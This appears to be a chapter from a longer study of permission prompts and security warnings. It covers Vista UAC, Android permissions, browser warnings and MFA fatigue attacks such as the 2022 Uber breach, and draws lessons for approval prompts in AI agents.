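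Windows Vista gave each administrator limited rights for everyday work and full rights for tasks that needed them, such as installing software or just opening the device manager. Before such a task, Windows switched the screen to a protected mode and showed a prompt. The protected mode stopped malicious programs from imitating the prompt to trick the user into clicking yes.

In Windows Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (the time from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours). Many developers had made their programs require full rights unnecessarily. The prompts gave them a reason to stop, which made computers safer whether or not users read the prompts. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. With Vista's first service pack, the share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33%.

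The evidence about users is less encouraging. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack, and Fathi was concerned that they were answering out of habit. As with Claude Code's 97%, the approval rate alone can't show whether they were. In a laboratory study, which gives better evidence, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

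Microsoft responded in Windows 7 by reducing the number of prompts and explaining each one better. Windows itself had caused about 40% of the prompts. According to a later Microsoft post, also called *User Account Control*, some built-in components now received full rights without a prompt. The new dialogs offered a plain Yes or No and, according to Microsoft's *User Interface*, clearly showed the program's name, publisher and origin. When Microsoft tested early versions of the new design, 83% of participants could say why the dialog had appeared.

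The rise from 13% to 83% suggests that much of the confusion came from the old dialog's content rather than from the number of prompts, although Fathi does not say how closely the two tests matched. A user who can explain that an installer would change the system may still not know whether the installer is safe, and the publisher's name helps only if she knows which publishers to trust.

### Android's list of permissions

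Early versions of Android asked for permission only once, before installing an app. The user saw a list of everything the app would be able to do, such as reading her contacts or sending text messages, and had to accept the whole list or not install the app.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory as they installed an app on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know permissions existed.

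The online survey also tested understanding by showing each person three permission warnings and asking them to choose what each would let an app do. Some wrong answers were close to the right one, such as editing the calendar when the permission covered only reading it. Only 3% answered all three correctly. The permissions confused even the researchers, who found out only later that any app could view or edit the phone's photo library without permission, which changed the correct answer to their question about the camera.

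The laboratory group did better, with 24% showing competent though imperfect understanding. A fifth of the participants could also describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues therefore call the system neither a total success nor a complete failure, and suggest that the minority who understand permissions could protect everyone else by writing reviews. Reviews could work for an app that thousands of people install, but they would do little for a shell command that an agent writes for one developer's project, because she is probably the only person who will see it.

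### Why phones can't ask every time

A list of permissions shown before installation leaves out when the app will use them. A request for the user's location makes sense when she opens a map, but less so when she is playing a card game. Apple's iOS already asked for permission the first time an app tried to use certain kinds of data, and Android began doing the same in version 6.0.

Asking every time would give the user even more context. To find out how many prompts this would produce, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, most of them trivial, such as checks for an internet connection. The researchers then narrowed the count to four kinds of sensitive activity: learning the user's location, reading her text messages, sending text messages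 and reading her browser history. Apps still did one of these things an average of 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds. At the 15 seconds per prompt assumed in the earlier calculation, reading them all would take

5,111 × 15 seconds ≈ 21 hours a day.

The user often wouldn't be there to answer, either. Apps made 60% of all their requests while the phone's screen was off.

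At the end of the week, the researchers showed the participants screenshots taken when an app used a sensitive permission. The participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 permission requests. The figure was 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it was running in the background. Their most common reason was that the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed location data.

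Participants tried to pick what each app had requested from five options before seeing the answer. They were right 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it wasn't, compared with 20% for random guessing. The screen is therefore a poor guide to what the software is doing. This matters for agents because their users may follow the general progress of a task without knowing what a particular command does.

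### How well the first answer predicts the rest

Asking once and reusing the answer avoids repeated prompts, but the answer may not fit later requests. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how often this happens. For about a month, 131 people carried phones that asked them once a day whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. They said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests. Refusing had no effect on the app, so the figure may overstate how often people would refuse if it meant losing a feature.

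About half of the participants (53%), called "Defaulters", allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. The others, called "Contextuals", varied their answers more, partly depending on whether the app was visible. The table shows the median share of requests for which each policy would have matched the user's own answer.

| Policy | Contextuals | Defaulters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
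| Ask at installation, then allow everything | 44% | 6% | 25% |
| Ask on first use, then reuse the answer | 64% | 93% | 85% |

Asking on first use would have produced only about 12 prompts per person over the study. It suited the Defaulters well, but more than a third of its decisions were wrong for a typical Contextual user.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers counted only requests that exposed sensitive data. Android also prompts for harmless requests, such as an app checking whether the phone has a GPS receiver. The researchers' earlier work found that 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. A user may therefore approve a harmless check and allow the app to track her later without another prompt.

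"Always allow" creates the same difficulty for an agent's user, because later commands may have a different purpose. Wijesekera and colleagues later trained software to predict each person's answers, an approach designers could also try for agents.

### Consent dialogs that look like licence agreements

Some dialogs give people the information they need in a form they have learned to accept without reading. *Trained to accept?* (2010), by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw a consent dialog. The dialog had twelve versions, which differed in features such as the politeness of the request and the button text.

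Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. This surprised the researchers, because studies in social psychology had found that politeness makes people more willing to agree. They concluded that people were used to end-user licence agreements, the long legal texts people must accept before using a program. The more a dialog resembled such an agreement, the more readily people accepted it. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, the researchers looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help.

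This resembles the generalization in the Batman experiment. But people also learn from licence agreements that they have no real choice, since refusing means doing without the program. They may then click "accept" even when they could safely refuse. The same habit may affect cookie banners, although the law sets its own conditions for consent to cookies. The result suggests that an agent's prompts should make clear that the user can refuse and what will happen if she does.

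### Why people approve some prompts and ignore others

Websites can ask for permission to send notifications, which appear even after the user has left the site. Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) reports that the test version of its browser showed about 18 million of these prompts in a month. Users accepted fewer than 3% of them, and almost 19% of the prompts led people to leave the site immediately. *"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) reports that notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts in Google's Chrome.

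These low rates contrast with the rates for other prompts:

| Prompt | Accepted | If the user doesn't accept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, change to the system | 89–91% | The program can't make the change | Fathi |
| Firefox, camera or microphone | About 85% | The site gets no picture or sound | Mozilla |
| Chrome on Android, notifications | 21% | The page usually works as before | Bilogrevic and colleagues |
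| Chrome on a computer, notifications | 10% | The page usually works as before | Bilogrevic and colleagues |
| Firefox, notifications | Under 3% | The page usually works as before | Mozilla |

People tend to give whichever answer lets them continue what they were doing. In Vista, that meant approving the change, whereas a website's visitor can ignore the request and read the page. The table doesn't prove that this explains the difference, since people probably also want working video calls more than notifications. But it suggests that repeated prompts don't always lead to repeated approval. An agent's prompt is like Vista's because the task stops until the user answers, and refusing may end it, so a tired user is likely to approve.

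Users can have good reasons for ignoring a prompt. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, surveyed 25,706 Chrome users about prompts they had just seen, and most gave a rational reason for their decision. People can make up reasons afterwards, but not wanting a news site's notifications is a good reason, and users can decide that without reading the prompt carefully.

### How browsers cut the number of requests

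A website that asks every visitor for permission to send notifications gains a few subscribers but interrupts everyone else. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), by Böhme and Jens Grossklags, argues that every unnecessary prompt uses up attention that users need for other prompts. In one month, Firefox users saw 1.45 billion notification prompts and clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times, which would add up to about 32 years at two seconds per click.

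From Firefox 72 on, Mozilla let sites show a permission prompt only after the user had clicked, tapped or pressed a key. Otherwise, a small icon appears in the address bar, which the user can click to see the prompt. When Mozilla tried the rule in Nightly, an early test version, users accepted 52% of the prompts they saw for the first time on a site. In the ordinary version, which did not yet have the rule, existing users accepted 24% of first-time prompts that followed such an action, and new users accepted 56%. Users accepted only about 1% of all prompts in that version.

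Part of this difference may arise because the websites that wait for a click before asking are the ones with a good reason to send notifications. The new rule stopped many of the others from asking. This also benefited users, since the remaining prompts were much more often worth answering.

Chrome still let sites ask to send notifications, but made some requests less conspicuous. BGR's *Google is making Chrome notification requests less annoying this year* (2020) reports that Chrome 80 introduced a quieter prompt, which appeared automatically for people who usually refused and on sites where few people accepted. In the version Google tested, the quieter prompt appeared after three refusals in a row within 28 days, or on the 5% of sites with the lowest acceptance rates, according to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024). Bilogrevic and colleagues report that in an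 experiment with more than 40 million users, quieter prompts cut unnecessary clicks by up to 30% and reduced acceptances by less than 5%.

Google later replaced these thresholds with a model that runs on the user's device and predicts which prompts they won't want. *Don't Interrupt Me* reports a precision above 99%, meaning that the model was almost always right when it quieted a prompt. Its recall for notifications was 96%, so it missed about 4% of the notification prompts it should have quieted. These results are impressive, but high precision is easier to reach when users reject most prompts. On computers, users accept only 10% of notification requests, so a rule that quieted every prompt would already be right about 90% of the time.

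The latest changes also cover permissions people have already given. In October 2025, Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* reported that Chrome would start withdrawing notification permission from sites a user rarely visits. In Google's tests, this greatly reduced unwanted alerts without affecting how people used the ones they wanted, according to BetaNews' *Google is cutting off noisy websites in Chrome*. Android Authority also reports that Chrome 155 for Android replaces the prominent notification prompt with a smaller one that doesn't interrupt browsing.

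Agent designers could copy the expiry of unused permissions quite easily, but quieting prompts is riskier. When Chrome quiets a request, the site doesn't get permission unless the user acts, so a mistake means she misses some notifications, which she can still turn on. An agent would soon stop working if its requests went unanswered. To keep it working without asking the user, designers would have to allow actions by default, and a mistake could then let a harmful action through.

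### Making the user's own action the permission

One Vista user complained to Microsoft about having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". The complaint is fair when the user's own click caused the request, but malicious software can make the same request, and Vista showed a prompt in both cases.

In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, which avoids a separate permission prompt. As Felt and colleagues describe it, the system grants permission through actions the user already takes. When a user presses a camera button inside a messaging app, for example, the press itself gives the app permission to take a picture. The operating system has to control the button, since otherwise an app could get access to the camera through a button labelled "Play". The user doesn't have to interpret a warning, because she understands what the button does and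 presses it only when she wants a photograph.

Firefox applies a much weaker version of this to notifications. According to Harbach, a site may request permission to send them only if the user has interacted with the page in the past five seconds. Any interaction counts, even one unrelated to notifications, so the browser still has to ask whether the user wants them.

An agent can use the stronger version when a user's action determines exactly what will happen. If she drags a contract into the conversation, the program can treat this as permission to read that one file. If the agent drafts an email and leaves it for her to send, pressing "Send" both authorizes and sends it. She might still press it without reading, but the screen shows her the finished email rather than a description of a tool call.

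A typed instruction is less precise than a button. "Email the signed contract to Dana" seems to authorize one message, but the model has to work out which file and which Dana the user means. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which commands to run. Wijesekera and colleagues argue that user-driven access control can't cover everything even on a phone, because apps use data too often and many legitimate uses don't follow from anything the user has just done. The problem is greater for agents, because people use them to avoid carrying out each step themselves.

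Some agents also operate a browser or a whole computer by moving the pointer and clicking. If the system can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's, the agent could press "Send" and appear to have the user's permission. User-driven access control would require the system to track who made each click and to reserve certain buttons for the user.

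## Browser security warnings and the effect of design

After years of studies like those on Vista and Android, many researchers concluded that security messages don't work. Lorrie Faith Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote a 2009 study of browser warnings, told SC Magazine, "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them." The best evidence against such a general claim is later records of millions of real browser warnings, which show that people turned back from most kinds of warning more often than not. How often they did so depended heavily on the design.

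### What the warnings mean

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate, a digital document in which a recognized authority vouches for the site's identity. The browser checks who issued the certificate, whether it names the right site and whether it has expired. If a check fails, the browser shows a certificate warning. It usually can't tell whether someone on the network is impersonating the site to read the user's data or the site's owner forgot to renew the certificate.

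Chrome and Firefox warn users about malware and phishing sites on a list that Google maintains. Malware sites spread harmful software, and phishing sites imitate genuine ones to collect passwords. Akhawe and Felt (2013) report in *Alice in Warningland* that nearly all of these warnings are correct, so users are almost always right to turn back. Certificate warnings are more like an agent's approval prompts because a great many of them are false alarms.

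### Warnings in the laboratory

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested phishing warnings on 60 people who believed they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that appeared to come from the shop and threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The link led to a fake login page, and the browser's response differed between groups.

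| Warning | Participants | Entered their details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

An active warning blocks the page until the user decides whether to continue. The passive warning, a small box that offered no choice and disappeared if the user was typing, worked no better than no warning.

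Internet Explorer's active warning looked much like the one the browser used for faulty certificates. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and people who recognized a warning were more likely to ignore it, which resembles the generalization in the Batman experiment. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Participants used the browser they already had, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although Egelman and colleagues found no significant differences in age, gender or time spent online.

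Some participants were safe without understanding why. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning at once, clicked the link again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding the websites were broken. The researchers describe such a warning as "failing safely", because even someone who doesn't read it is likely to do the safe thing. About a third of the people who turned back still believed the emails were genuine and that they would lose their orders.

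Certificate warnings were less effective. In *Crying Wolf*, the study Cranor was discussing, Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people, fewer than half of whom said they would continue past such a warning. The researchers then had 100 people look up information online in a laboratory. Akhawe and Felt report that the click-through rate on the participants' bank websites was 90% in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% in Firefox 3. On a university library's site, it was between 60% and 100%. Firefox 3 made the warning so hard to get past that some participants asked to switch browsers.

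The laboratory setting probably inflated these figures. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 80% of Firefox users clicked through on their bank's site. But more than 40% of all participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of the 57 participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

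### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided the laboratory by counting what people did when they met real warnings. Chrome and Firefox collect statistics from users who agree to share them, and over about ten weeks in 2013 these covered 25,405,944 warnings. The click-through rates were:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
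| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six kinds of warning, people turned back at least two-thirds of the time. The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is the least certain, since it comes from only 10,976 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions.

Akhawe and Felt argue that even the people who clicked through weren't necessarily oblivious, because they may have had good reason to think the warning was a false alarm. Chrome's certificate warning explained what was wrong, and users clicked through 82% of the time for an unrecognized issuer but only 57% of the time for an expired certificate. Firefox left this information to a second dialog, and the type of fault made little difference to how often its users clicked through. At least some Chrome users therefore seem to have taken in the explanation. Firefox's second dialog also had a box, ticked by default, for remembering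 the decision permanently. Users unticked it 21% of the time, and in those cases they had almost certainly looked at the dialog.

This is good evidence that a minority of users pay attention, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Chrome users clicked the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. Of the users who clicked through a warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds. Users clicked through warnings about the most common fault, an unrecognized issuer, faster than warnings about other faults. Akhawe and Felt take this as a sign of fatigue, though they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

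Chrome's high click-through rate for certificate warnings is partly due to how often it repeated them. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. If a user turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times, Firefox records one refusal and one click-through, a rate of 50%, while Chrome records one refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%, for the same behavior.

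Weinberger (2016) points out in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning the user considers false undermines trust without making the user safer, but that remembering an exception forever can make one mistake permanent. In a field experiment with six rules for how long Chrome should remember exceptions, people turned back at 56% to 70% of warnings, depending on the rule.

### A redesign that changed behavior more than understanding

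In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to design a better certificate warning for Chrome. Their preferred goal was comprehension, where the user understands the threat well enough to make an informed decision. They treated adherence as the fallback, which means that the user doesn't proceed past the warning. The adherence rate is 100% minus the click-through rate.

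They replaced the old heading, "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", with "Your connection is not private". Instead of a technical explanation, the new text said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. The researchers also used what they call opinionated design, which promotes the recommended choice visually. A bright blue button took the user away from the site, while the link to proceed appeared only after she clicked "Advanced". They tested the text and the design on users of pre-release versions of Chrome:

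| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |

The new text raised adherence by only about one percentage point, and the new design with a gray background raised it by another 26. After Google released the gray version, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% a few months later, so novelty alone can't explain the improvement. But most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, which gave them little chance to get used to the new design.

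Felt and colleagues tested comprehension with one-question surveys, which drew 7,537 answers. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. With the old text, 38% correctly chose the first answer. With the new text, 49% did, which is no better than guessing. Another question asked what a hacker might see if the user ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements with either text, and most thought that everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

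Survey respondents did better at judging false alarms. They considered an attack more likely on a banking site than on a site for watching movies, whichever browser's text they saw. They were in no danger and may have given the questions little thought, but people facing real warnings also often decide within a couple of seconds.

### Steering people and informing them

A warning's design can steer users even when its text fails to inform them, because the designer has already decided which answer is better and users only have to follow the cue. An informed user decides case by case. She might continue to her company's test server, knowing that a colleague made its certificate, but turn back when her bank's certificate fails on airport Wi-Fi. A user who just follows the blue button turns back both times. This keeps her safe from attack, but she can't reach the test server, and her choice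 doesn't show that she understood the danger.

*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a small study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, shows that people may choose a clear safe option with little reading. Five participants chose "Back to safety" when shown a certificate warning, and one of them clicked it immediately while still distracted by a conversation.

Adherence also differs from the catch rate. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which certificate warnings came from real attacks, so their 62% includes every false alarm that people heeded, and the share of attacks that users turned back from may be higher or lower. For malware warnings, the two measures are nearly the same because almost every warning is correct. Firefox users therefore turned back from about 93% of the malware sites they were warned about, and Chrome users from about 77%.

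### The reasons people give

In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. They found that users' reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning varied with the situation, and that no single problem, such as habituation, dominated. According to *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), the most common reasons for ignoring a certificate warning were knowing and trusting the site, for example because it belonged to the user or the user's employer.

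In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited, but on some days ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they already knew.

Trusting a website is a poor reason to dismiss a certificate warning, because an attacker may be on the network between the user and the site. A reputable site can also expose visitors to malware by loading an advertisement from a malicious source. Users who dismiss warnings because they trust the site may be paying attention but not understand the threat, so better explanations might help them more than a more striking design.

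The survey is weaker evidence against habituation, because people can't easily report a decline in attention that they haven't noticed.

### Removing false alarms at the source

Google also tried to make false certificate warnings less common. In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) estimate that users saw hundreds of millions of these warnings each month. To find the causes, they analyzed 361 million error reports that Chrome users had volunteered over a year. They could automatically identify a cause for about 63% of the reports. Roughly half of these errors came from misconfigured websites, and the rest from the user's own device or network.

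On Windows, a third of the reports came from computers with the wrong date or time. A certificate is valid only between two dates, so a clock that is behind can make a new certificate look as if it isn't valid yet. On Android, more than a third involved websites that hadn't sent all the certificates a phone needed for its check. At one point, a bug in Avast's antivirus software was causing about 1.5 million warnings a week. The researchers reported it, and Avast released a fix.

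None of these problems required the user to decide whether she was under attack. Someone with a slow clock needs to correct it, and a website's owner or the browser needs to deal with missing certificates. Acer and colleagues made four changes to Chrome, including messages that help users fix the problem, and expected these to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. If every replaced warning was a false alarm, the share of real attacks among the remaining warnings would rise by a third.

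### What carries over to agents

The browser studies show that people can heed warnings outside the laboratory, even when they want to see the page behind the warning. They don't show that people would do as well with an agent's prompts, which are far more frequent. Someone who gets one certificate warning a month would take more than three years to see as many as a developer who answers forty prompts in an afternoon.

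A browser warning also interrupts something the user has just done, so she knows which page she wanted and how much she needs it. An agent's prompt concerns a step that the agent chose, perhaps while she was working on something else. Leaving a suspicious website is usually a sensible default, but refusing an agent's command holds up work she asked for, and the command is usually harmless.

This makes steering much less useful for agents. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, and a design like Chrome's persuades users to refuse 58% of all prompts. For every 2,000 prompts, they would refuse about 1,160 harmless actions to stop at most one harmful one. They would probably turn the prompts off long before that. Steering users towards approval would keep the agent working, but it would defeat the purpose of the safety check.

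Technical skill may not stop users from clicking through warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's malware warnings. These mixed results give little reason to assume that developers will be especially careful when approving a coding agent's actions.

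Google's work on false alarms is easier to apply to agents. Designers can identify which harmless actions cause the most prompts and stop requiring approval for them.

Copying the malware warnings would be harder. Browsers can rely on a shared list of dangerous websites, but a similar list of shell commands would miss the altered test script.

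## MFA fatigue attacks and the 2022 Uber breach

In an MFA fatigue attack, also called push bombing, an attacker sends a person login approval requests until she accepts one. She can refuse each request, but refusing doesn't stop him from sending another. By contrast, someone who turns back from a browser warning usually doesn't see it again unless she returns to the site. MFA fatigue attacks are therefore a good test of the last condition for a meaningful approval, freedom to refuse.

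### How push approval works

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires people to prove who they are in at least two ways when they log in. They might use something they know (for example, a password), something they have (a phone), or something they are (a fingerprint). A criminal who steals a password still can't log in without the second proof.

With push approval, that proof comes from the user's phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the steps. The user enters her username and password, and the login service sends a notification to an app on her phone, which she opens to approve the request. If she doesn't answer in time, the login fails. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that approving a push notification took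 nearly 8 seconds on average.

Push-based MFA is vulnerable because anyone who enters a user's password triggers a request on her phone, and approving it logs that person in. CISA warns that an attacker can generate hundreds of requests in a short time. The attacker gets in if the user accepts even one, whether by accident, to stop the notifications, or because she mistakes it for her own.

### The arithmetic of repetition

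Suppose a user accepts any single request with probability a. She then refuses it with probability 1 − a. If her answers are independent, she refuses all of n requests with probability (1 − a)^n, so the chance that she accepts at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^n.

Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, provides a starting value for a. Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, reports that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A simple approval is one that doesn't require the user to enter a code from the login screen. With a = 0.01, the formula gives:

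| Requests sent | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The later rows depend heavily on the assumption that requests are independent. Microsoft's figure is the share of users who accept a first request, not the rate at which one user accepts a hundred. The table assumes that every user has a 1% chance of accepting each request. If instead 1% of users accept anything and the rest never accept, a hundred requests to a randomly chosen user would succeed only 1% of the time. Reality is probably somewhere in between, so the table may overstate the risk to a typical user.

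A user's chance of accepting may also change as the requests continue. She might realize she is under attack and report it, or she might become desperate to silence her phone. If her chance of accepting starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each request, the attacker has a 43% chance of success within ten requests, over four times the figure in the table.

Independence is a safer assumption when each request goes to a different person, because repetition can't wear anyone down. If an attacker has the passwords of 100 unrelated users and sends each a single request, and each user has a 1% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 63%. A company can be at risk even if nearly all of its employees are careful.

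If a refusal is final, n in the formula is 1 and the attacker's chance of success stays at a. If he can keep asking, and the user's chance of accepting never falls below some fixed level above zero, he will almost certainly succeed eventually. A "Deny" button therefore gives her little freedom to refuse unless pressing it also limits further requests.

### What happened at Uber

Uber announced on 15 September 2022 that it was responding to a cybersecurity incident, and gave a fuller account four days later. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's Uber password on the dark web, after malware on the contractor's personal device exposed it. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests initially kept the attacker out, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

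From there, the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, which gave him greater access to internal tools, including Slack. He posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel and made some internal sites display a graphic image. He also downloaded some internal messages and accessed information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber was still investigating, but had found no sign that he reached the systems behind its apps, users' accounts, or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories.

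The attacker told a different story in press reports. According to HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, he said he had texted an Uber worker while posing as corporate IT and persuaded the worker to reveal a password. In its statement, Uber mentions no such message and gives another likely source for the password.

If someone posing as IT support also influenced the approval, the contractor may have been deceived rather than worn down. Uber doesn't say how many requests the contractor received, over what period, or why the contractor finally accepted one. The confirmed facts fit an MFA fatigue attack, but they don't prove that the contractor accepted because of fatigue.

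### Cisco and the review of Lapsus$

In the breach that Cisco discovered on 24 May 2022, the attacker combined repeated push requests with deceptive phone calls. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's threat research group, reports that the attacker had first taken over an employee's personal Google account, which held a saved copy of the employee's Cisco password. The employee reported several calls over a number of days from people who claimed to represent support organizations the employee trusted.

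The employee eventually accepted a request, which let the attacker into Cisco's private network. The attacker then registered new devices for MFA, so that one approval in effect allowed later logins without the employee. Cisco removed the attacker and says it identified no impact on its business.

Uber believed its attacker was affiliated with a hacking group called Lapsus$, and Cisco Talos linked the Cisco attacker to the same group, among others. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, investigated Lapsus$ and similar groups. Its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes Lapsus$ as a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers. The group broke into well-defended companies mostly without advanced methods.

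MFA fatigue was one of several techniques these groups used. The Board reports that attackers sometimes sent the requests late at night, possibly because people were more likely to accept them then. In a few cases, attackers posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the requests.

Some attackers paid employees to approve MFA prompts. A bribed employee's approval can meet all four conditions for meaningful approval, but it fails as a safety check because she no longer wants to protect her employer.

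The review is better evidence of how these attacks work than of how common they are. Only six of the twelve targeted organizations the Board contacted provided information. In Microsoft's post, Weinert writes that MFA fatigue attacks are clearly "on the rise" but gives no counts.

### Mistaking an attacker's request for one's own

Controlled experiments have mostly studied confusion rather than exhaustion. In *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021), 20 people each logged in to a test account 32 times. Half of the logins were normal. In the other half, two requests from a simulated attacker arrived along with the participant's own. The researchers had told participants to check the login details and to deny or ignore anything that looked wrong, but not that the study was about attacks.

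The attack succeeded 68% of the time when the attacker's requests showed a different location and network address from the participant's own, and about 99% of the time when the details matched. Using the same formula as above, the researchers calculate that the 68% rate would rise to about 90% with two attempts and 97% with three. They say the formula assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which would be wrong if some people always check the location and others never do.

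The study was small, and participants had no real account to lose. But half of their logins involved an attack, far more than anyone would face in ordinary use. The prevalence effect suggests that people would be less vigilant when attacks are rare.

This 68% is far higher than Microsoft's 1%, though the two studies differed in many ways. A likely reason for the gap is that participants in the experiment had just tried to log in and were waiting for a request. People seem to be much better at refusing an unexpected request than at spotting a false one among requests they expect.

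One proposed remedy is to show a code on both the login screen and the phone, and tell users to approve only if the codes match. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested this on 65 people in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*. Participants approved over 95% of the genuine requests, but also about half of those with mismatched codes. Using six characters instead of four made no significant difference. The researchers had explained the purpose of the codes, but the design still let participants press "Approve" without looking at either one.

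### What each defence changes

Number matching removes that shortcut. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the app on her phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on his screen, so she can't approve the request by accident. Microsoft's version uses a two-digit number. If 1% of users still tried to approve an attacker's request by guessing the number at random, the chance of success per request would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. An attacker who sent a hundred requests would have only about a 1% chance of getting one approved.

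An attacker can still try to trick the user into entering the right number, for example by posing as IT support. Number matching therefore protects well against fatigue but less well against deception.

Added context shows users where a login comes from and which app it is for. This helps them tell an attacker's request from their own, but only if they read the details. In the 2021 experiment, mismatched details reduced the attack's success from about 99% to 68%, so most attacks still succeeded. Weinert reports that number matching and added context together eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in Microsoft's studies of real customers. Number matching probably accounts for most of this effect, since it works even when users don't read the details.

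Limits on requests address repetition directly. If a service blocked further attempts after three requests, the attacker's chance in the formula's 1% example would fall from 63% to 3%. *Everything is Yes*, by the login provider Okta, describes how security teams can detect an attack by counting the requests sent to one person within ten minutes. Weinert recommends automatically making users change their password after a risky login attempt that they didn't approve. The change gives the user's refusal a lasting effect, because the attacker can't send more requests without the new password.

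Phishing-resistant keys go further by removing the approval request, so a remote attacker can't send the user a notification to approve. She instead proves her identity with a physical security key or with hardware built into her phone or computer. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't get a usable response. The main standard for such keys is FIDO2, which the Cyber Safety Review Board found to be the most resilient option.

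| Defence | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Added context | The user can't tell whose login it is | She doesn't read the details |
| Limits on requests, password changes | Refusing doesn't stop the requests | She accepts an early request |
| Number matching | She approves by accident or to stop the notifications | An attacker tricks her into entering the number |
| Phishing-resistant keys | She has to judge whether a request is genuine | An attacker steals a login session that is already open |

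CISA urged all organizations to adopt phishing-resistant MFA and recommended number matching as an interim measure for those that couldn't yet do so. The White House budget office required US federal agencies to use phishing-resistant methods. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app from 8 May 2023 and no longer let administrators turn it off, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft enforces number matching to fight MFA fatigue attacks* (2023).

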